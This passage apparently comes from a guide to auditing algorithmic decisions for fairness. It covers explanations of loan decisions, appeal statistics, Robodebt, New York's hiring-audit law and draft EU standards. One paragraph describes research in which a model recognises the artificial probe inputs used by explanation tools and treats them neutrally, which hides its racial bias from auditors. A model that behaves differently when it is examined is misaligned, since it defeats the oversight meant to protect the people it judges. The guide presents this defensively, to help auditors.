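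The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would require the organisation to show that the person using a right had an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include using a right with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer facing a discrimination claim might try to interpret too broadly. The news site netzpolitik.org notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

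### The main kinds of explanation

An organisation can explain a decision in several ways, and Ana could do different things with each.

A general description of the model explains what data it uses and how it combines them. Ana could learn from it that the bank considers debts, but not that the bank's record of her own debts is wrong.

A factor list shows how much each item raised or lowered Ana's score. With a simple points system, the bank can get these amounts directly. With a complex model, software usually estimates them by changing the inputs many times and observing how the output changes. Ana's list would show that she lost 12 points for an unpaid debt, and she would see the mistake at once.

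A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. The CJEU's suggestion about different data seems to refer to this kind of explanation. Without the debt, Ana would have had 64 points and received the loan. Suppose an extra €4,000 of income would have added 9 points and taken her to 61, which would also have been enough. Both explanations are true, but if the bank sends only the one about income, Ana will think she needs a better job, and the false debt record will stay.

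An example-based explanation compares an applicant with earlier applicants who had similar details. It can be easy to follow, but the bank chooses what counts as similar and has to protect the other applicants' privacy.

The auditor can test the reasons given in a decision letter against the model. If the letter names a debt as the main reason, the auditor removes the debt from the applicant's data and runs the model again. Repeating this for a few hundred letters shows how often the stated reason made a difference, and whether the letters are less accurate for one group. The auditor should also look for vague reasons, such as "insufficient credit history", which gives an applicant less to correct than "no record of your account with this bank before 2024".

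### Experiments on noticing discrimination

Explanations can reveal open discrimination. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked 160 people recruited online to judge the fairness of predictions about reoffending. Race had affected some of the predictions. Participants noticed this best when the explanation showed that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of another race.

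Few organisations would openly put race or sex into a model, and proxies are much harder to spot. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this with loan decisions in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Some participants saw a model biased directly through gender, while others saw one biased through the applicant's university, which was linked to gender. Explanations helped participants detect the direct bias but not the proxy bias, and in both conditions they tended to make participants agree more with the biased model. Telling participants about the bias and about the link between university and gender helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

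A plausible explanation can make people more likely to accept a biased recommendation. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to infer someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from an AI system that highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Participants overruled stereotypical recommendations more often when the highlighted words revealed gender, and accepted more of the system's stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of highlighting helped them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

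The participants in these experiments judged other people's cases. Someone in Ana's position knows her own history and has more reason to read closely, so she may be better at finding factual errors. But she is no more able to recognise a proxy, because that requires data on many applicants.

A company could also conceal discrimination deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can defeat two popular tools that estimate which factors influenced a decision. The tools feed a model altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that classified real people by race but recognised the artificial copies and treated them neutrally, so the tools often attributed its decisions to harmless factors. An auditor can guard against this by running paired tests with realistic cases instead of relying on the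 company's explanation software.

### From a correction to a new decision

Once Ana knows the reason, she can ask for a correction. The GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate data corrected, normally within a month. In the United States, a credit agency must generally investigate a disputed record within 30 days. She can prove that she repaid a debt, but she can't correct a prediction in the same way, because every fact in the file may be right. For example, the bank's model might rate her a poor risk because of her postcode.

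A correction has to reach everyone who used the wrong record. If a bank changes its own copy and the credit agency doesn't, the next lender will refuse the applicant too. The auditor can follow 50 corrections from the request to the new score and count how many led to a new decision without the applicant having to ask again.

Unlike staff doing routine reviews, the person who reconsiders a refusal has been told by the applicant where to look. The auditor should check whether reviewers can act on that information. In a sample of cases where the applicant supplied decisive proof, they should have overturned nearly all the refusals. If they overturned few, they may lack the authority, or may be checking only that the software worked as designed.

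Outside the bank, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority about an infringement. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not require it to settle the complainant's own case.

These routes can be very slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, after which the case returned to the German court. Few people would pursue a refused loan for more than five years, so the number of court cases is a very poor measure of how many people an organisation has wronged. In the same ruling, the CJEU confirmed that courts must be able to fully review an authority's rejection of a complaint, which matters when the authority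 has accepted a company's account too readily.

### How to read appeal figures

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims in a year, and claimants appeal 200 of those refusals and win 120. The agency might report that 1.2% of its refusals were wrong (120 ÷ 10,000), while a critic might claim that 60% were (120 ÷ 200).

Successful appeals alone don't establish the error rate among refusals. Dividing them by all refusals gives that rate only if every refusal without an appeal was correct. Dividing them by all appeals gives it only if people who appeal are typical, but those with strong cases are more likely to try.

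To find out, the agency asks experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of 400 of the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed. They find that 40, or 10%, were wrong, so about 980 of the unappealed refusals were probably wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 730 to 1,310. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives about 1,100 wrong refusals, or 11% of all refusals, which means appeals corrected only about one in nine of the wrong refusals.

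The auditor should also read the appeal files. Some of the 120 may have won with documents that the agency could not have had at the time, which is a different problem from a faulty model. Some of the 80 who lost may have had a valid case. Staff who re-examine cases should apply the same legal standard as the appeal body, without seeing the model's score.

### Why some groups appeal less

Appeal rates depend on more than the quality of the decisions. To appeal, people need to understand the decision letter, meet the deadline and find the documents. Someone who works shifts, reads the language poorly or has a disability that makes the form hard to use may give up. A migrant may fear that a dispute will affect a residence permit, and an employee may fear the employer's reaction. People who have had bad experiences with an agency may not appeal because they expect to lose. Free legal advice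 in one city can raise its appeal rate without any change in the decisions.

Suppose the 10,000 refusals split equally between two groups, and staff check 200 refusals without an appeal from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 150 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 90 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Wrong refusals found in the random check | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
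| Estimated wrong refusals without an appeal | 291 | 693 |
| Estimated wrong refusals in total | 381 | 723 |

The random check indicates that group B suffers nearly twice as many wrong refusals as group A. The difference between 6% and 14% is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.7). Counting only successful appeals would make it appear that the agency wrongs group A three times as often as group B. Appeals corrected 24% of group A's wrong refusals and only 4% of group B's, so they widened the gap.

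Retraining the model on successful appeals would make this worse, because most of the corrections would come from group A. The auditor should report the appeal rate, the success rate and the result of the random check for each group. Where groups are too small for that, the auditor can at least interview advice centres to find out why people don't appeal.

### Robodebt and the tribunal rulings nobody acted on

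Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years even though people challenged it successfully. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income benefit recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient did not supply payslips or other details, the department could divide the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a student receives benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The method used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, but it particularly disadvantaged people with casual or seasonal work. The scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000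 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It traced a series of warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging did not fit the law | The scheme went ahead in 2015 |
| Late 2016 and early 2017 | Complaints and press reports multiplied as the scheme expanded, and staff raised concerns | The government changed letters and procedures but kept averaging |
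| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed the method |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people | The report did not find averaging unlawful |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found the method unlawful | The Department of Social Services left the advice in draft |
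| November 2019 | The government conceded a Federal Court case | It stopped relying on averaging alone |

Carney made several more rulings of the same kind in 2017. Each cancelled or reduced one person's debt, and the department treated each as a single case. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not learn from them. An appeal would have taken the question to a level where decisions were public, but the department did not bring one.

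The outside check failed as well. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Ministers and senior officials had a strong reason not to look closely, because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

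Most recipients never reached the tribunal. They had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to disprove a debt that the department had not properly established, and many paid instead. The low appeal rate could have looked like evidence that the debts were correct.

The useful evidence was in the reasons the tribunal gave for its rulings. An auditor who sorted the 2017 rulings by the rule in dispute would have found averaging repeatedly, and could then have asked how many other debts relied on it. A count of complaints would not have identified this fault, because people complained about letters, waiting times and debt collectors as well as the sums.

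## The audit report and the risk that remains

The results of bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 are meant to be public, so outsiders can check what fairness reports contain. Researchers and state officials who checked found that many reports omit facts a reader needs to interpret the results.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). This took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public list and employers post audits in different parts of their websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants.

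| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No indication of the job | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

Readers need to know which job a ratio covers because combining several jobs can hide a disparity in each of them, as in the pymetrics data. The ratios below 0.8 all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The law compares each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison.

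Several audits lacked race or sex data for a large majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest ratio each group could have had. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and the tool selected none of them, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider this assumption unlikely. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is more useful, but it is still a worst case, not an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact.

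Auditors may use "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number function. Such scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough applicants every group's ratio will be near 1, however biased the tool is. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Real data could also be hard to interpret, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, that appeared to include some of the same results. Pooling may explain the overlap, but the researchers could not confirm it.

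Some companies and auditors still drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

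### Employers that published no audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on 391 employers that 155 students checked in the first months of enforcement. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs has too little influence to fall under the law. An employer may also have commissioned an audit and withheld it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

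Withholding a bad result can make financial sense, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a published result could cost much more than the fine. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear about whether fines apply per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

The published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general because they leave out employers that saw their results and chose not to publish. In an early collection of 13 published audits, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be.

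### Interviews with auditors

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees described problems that a reader of the finished audits could not see. One said getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles, and others said confidentiality agreements kept them from the data. Another said some clients supplied little data until the first results indicated a problem.

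The rules gave so little guidance on choosing data that, according to one interviewee, an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, which the city's rules prohibit. The study included too few interviews to show how common these practices are.

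The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor may do besides auditing. Some prepared clients for the audit or advised them on correcting bias, and one argued working closely with a client improved the audit. Others thought such advice was incompatible with independence and pointed out that US law bars a company's financial auditors from selling it certain other services. Some employers had another of their departments carry out the audit, which is hard to reconcile with the audit law's ban on auditors having a financial interest in the employer.

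### How the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

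These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the HireVue audits with repeated results. The city declined to investigate all 17 potential violations fully, so it is unclear how many were real. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that published none.

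The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build that expertise. When the Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

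The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement may still become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies on enforcement investigations, so it has an interest in stressing the risk.

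### What the report should state

The failures in New York suggest a minimum list of contents.

| Item | What the report should state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings, job and date of first use | Without a version number, readers cannot tell whether a tool changed between two audits |
| Data | Start and end dates, whose records they are, and any invented cases | Some 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit |
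| Exclusions | How many people the auditor left out, why, and how they fared | Auditors may omit ratios for groups below 2% of the data, which often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants |
| Group sizes | Applicants and selections in each group | In some audits, the selection rate did not match the counts in the same table |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and the range that missing group data allow | A ratio above 0.8 may be compatible with a much lower one |
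| Untested areas | Groups, jobs and stages that the audit did not cover | Nearly every New York audit covered only race and sex |
| Failed tests | Every planned test and its result, including failures that the company later corrected | Readers cannot otherwise detect selective reporting |
| Auditor's interests | Who paid, who chose the data, and what else the auditor sells to the client | Auditors disagree about whether advising a client is compatible with independence |

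Gerchick and colleagues also recommend publishing the selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, which can narrow the range of possible ratios.

For tools that give scores, the report should compare groups at the employer's real cut-off as well as at the median, which New York uses. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 10% of men and 5% of women do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5.

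Companies may resist publishing failed tests because claimants could use them in court. The auditor can reduce this concern by reporting the date of the failure, the correction and the retest result together. A failed test followed by a correction and a successful retest is better evidence of a working process than a single pass with no history.

Old reports should stay online. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator for a public archive, in a machine-readable format.

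### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The auditor submits 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. In 40 pairs only the man's CV advances, and in another 40 only the woman's does. About as many decisions change when the auditor submits the same CV twice. The gap between the rates at which men's and women's CVs advance is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 percentage points either way. The whole interval is within the 1-point limit the auditor set in advance.

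The records of a year's real applications look very different.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 1,350 of 2,700 (50%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |
| Career gap | 30 of 300 (10%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) |
| All | 1,380 of 3,000 (46%) | 1,020 of 3,000 (34%) |

Women advance at a rate of 0.34 and men at 0.46, so the women's impact ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.46 = 0.74. Before interpreting the conflict between this ratio and the paired test, the auditor checks that both sets of results come from the same system version, settings and type of job. Here they do, and both results are correct. Men and women with the same career history advance at the same rate, which agrees with the paired test. The overall rates differ because 40% of the women have a career gap, compared with 10% of the men.

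The auditor should report the two results separately, without letting the better one offset the worse, because the paired test is evidence about direct discrimination and the outcome records are evidence about indirect discrimination. If the report said only that the tool passed its bias test, that would be true of the paired test but would hide the disparity in outcomes. Saying that the tool discriminates against women would claim too much, because the employer may be able to justify its use of career gaps.

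Suppose another 400 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 160 of them. A fair wording would be:

> From October 2025 to September 2026, version 4.2 of the tool advanced 34% of women and 46% of men who applied for warehouse supervisor jobs. The impact ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.79). Depending on the sex of 400 applicants who did not state it, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.88, but women's rate was lower in every case. Changing only the name on a CV made a difference of no more than 1 percentage point, the agreed limit. The disparity comes from the tool's treatment of career gaps, which were four times as common among women. The employer supplied no evidence that career gaps predict performance in this job. The audit did not cover ethnic origin, disability or the interviews. The auditor finds a disadvantage for women that the employer has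 not justified. A court would have to decide whether it is unlawful.

Conversely, a tool might mark down CVs with women's names in a paired test even though men and women advance at equal rates in use. This could happen at a company where the women who apply are all very strong candidates. The report should still record that the tool failed the paired test.

### Judging the residual risk

Suppose the employer removes career gaps from the model, and the auditor runs the same year's applications through the new version. It advances 43% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.93. The residual risk is the unfair treatment that could still happen after this correction and any other safeguards.

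*AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the organisation itself. An employer that lists only lawsuits and bad publicity has therefore not assessed the risks the standard covers. For fairness, it helps to judge separately how many people are affected and how reversible the harm is.

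Auditors should base the likelihood on outcome records and tests wherever possible. In the example, the remaining gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5.5, so some disadvantage for women probably remains. The likelihood is unknown for ethnic origin and disability, which nobody tested, and the report should not record it as low.

If 3,000 women apply each year, a gap of 3 points means about 90 fewer women advance, with a range from 15 to 165. An average can also hide who bears the risk. If a benefits agency wrongly refuses 100 of its 20,000 claimants, the overall rate of wrongful refusal is 0.5%. But if 80 of those 100 are among the agency's 1,000 disabled claimants, the rate for disabled claimants is 8%.

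The auditor judges severity by how much a wrong decision harms the person. Missing one interview is usually less serious than losing the money for rent, and the same late payment does more harm to someone without savings. Reversibility depends on how fully and how quickly the organisation can repair the harm. An employer can interview a wrongly rejected applicant while the job is open, but can offer little once someone else has been hired. The Dutch student finance agency can refund students, but some of them waited more than ten years.

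Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A letter that is almost always late might score 5 × 1 = 5, and a wrongful eviction that is very unlikely might score 1 × 5 = 5. Few people would consider these equally acceptable, so the report should give likelihood and severity separately, with the evidence for each.

Small risks can also add up. If a system has five independent faults that each wrongly reject 1% of suitable applicants, together they reject 4.9%. The draft standard has separate steps for evaluating individual risks and the overall residual risk.

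### Who may accept the risk, and on what terms

The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The draft standard requires them to set objective criteria for that judgment but doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. It discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Two providers could therefore follow the same process and accept very different disparities. An auditor should check that the provider set its criteria before seeing the results.

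The deployer has to decide whether to use the system on its own applicants or claimants. The person who accepts the risk should be someone who is responsible for the decisions the system affects and has the power to stop the system, such as a director of human resources or, in Amsterdam's case, the official in charge of social affairs. The vendor should not make this decision, because it earns money if the system stays in use. The auditor should not make it either, because they would then have to judge their own decision at the next audit.

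The people who bear the risk seldom have a say in accepting it. Before deciding whether to accept the risk, the organisation can show the assessment to staff representatives or a claimants' committee, and publish their objections with its answers. Nobody can accept a risk if doing so would break the law, so if a paired test shows that a tool marks down applicants with women's names, the employer has to correct the tool or stop using it.

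A decision to continue should come with conditions. For the warehouse employer, they might be:

| Condition | Deadline | If the employer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm from the logs that the live version ignores career gaps | Before the next vacancy | Recruiters work without the scores |
| Reconsider applicants with career gaps whom the tool rejected for jobs that are still open | 14 days | No offers for those jobs until the review is complete |
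| Test the application form with disabled applicants | 60 days | The employer offers another way to apply |
| Repeat the outcome analysis on new applications | Six months | The permission to use the tool ends |

Each condition also needs a named person and a record that would prove completion.

The acceptance should expire on a fixed date, and some events should end it earlier. Any change that makes a paired test out of date, such as a new model or cut-off, should lead to at least a partial audit. So should a monitoring result beyond the agreed limit, several successful complaints with the same cause, or new data on a group that the auditor could not test before. With only an annual expiry date, an employer could rely on an outdated report for eleven months if the vendor replaced its model a month after the audit.

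### Certificates and reasoned opinions

Some auditors end with a pass or a fail, and others with a written opinion that explains how far the evidence supports each conclusion.

A certificate is easier to use than a detailed report. A job applicant or a small employer may be unable to interpret pages of statistics, and a certificate lets a buyer compare two vendors quickly. It also requires the auditor to commit to an answer, and fixed criteria leave the client less room to negotiate over wording. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that an auditor should provide "a review, a score, or a grade" and no advice. Lam and colleagues propose a criterion audit that also ends in a certificate, but with published results for each condition.

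A pass or fail cannot describe the warehouse tool well, because a pass would hide its ratio of 0.74 and a fail would hide the finding that it does not react to names. A certificate also gives companies a reason to aim just above the limit. In New York, an auditor could issue a pass even when data was missing for most applicants, and a company could choose not to publish a failed audit.

A reasoned opinion can include conflicting evidence, untested groups and conditions. But a cautious auditor can add qualifications until the reader learns nothing from it, and a client can quote the one favourable sentence. Opinions by different auditors are also harder to compare.

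Financial auditors combine the two by giving reasons along with one of four standard conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors reach a conclusion under clear published guidelines. Applied to fairness, the four could be:

| Conclusion | Meaning in a fairness audit |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports every criterion |
| Qualified | The evidence supports the criteria except on the points listed |
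| Adverse | The system fails the criteria in a serious and widespread way |
| Disclaimer | The auditor had too little evidence to reach a conclusion |

This format seems better than a simple certificate, mainly because it allows a disclaimer. A disclaimer would have suited the New York audits in which race or sex was missing for most applicants. The uncorrected warehouse tool would receive a qualified or an adverse opinion, depending on how the criteria define a serious failure. None of the New York studies tested which format applicants understand best, so the choice rests more on argument than on evidence.

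### The draft European standard on bias

Auditors in the EU may later be able to take some of their criteria from prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. Work on it began in November 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design.

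Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This could be a weakness if a company's specification never mentions, say, disabled applicants. An auditor should compare the specification with the groups that discrimination law protects and report any that are missing.

The text of prEN 18283 can still change. If the EU lists the final standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. That presumption would not extend to equality law, so a company could follow the standard and still lose a discrimination case.

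The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is also unfinished. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German public comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says the draft includes methods for deciding whether a set of safeguards can reduce risk to an acceptable level.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international document published in 2024, already covers the treatment of unwanted bias in two kinds of machine learning task. Classification sorts cases into categories, such as "invite" and "reject", and regression predicts a number, such as the amount a borrower will repay. Summarising a CV with a chatbot is neither kind of task. The European bodies have adopted the document, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical specification and not a standard.

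An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes where bias comes from. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) includes bias in data and in human judgement, such as automation bias. An auditor can use the technical report as a checklist when planning tests. If a company says that it followed TS 12791, the audit report should name the techniques the company used and give the results for each group before and after they were applied.
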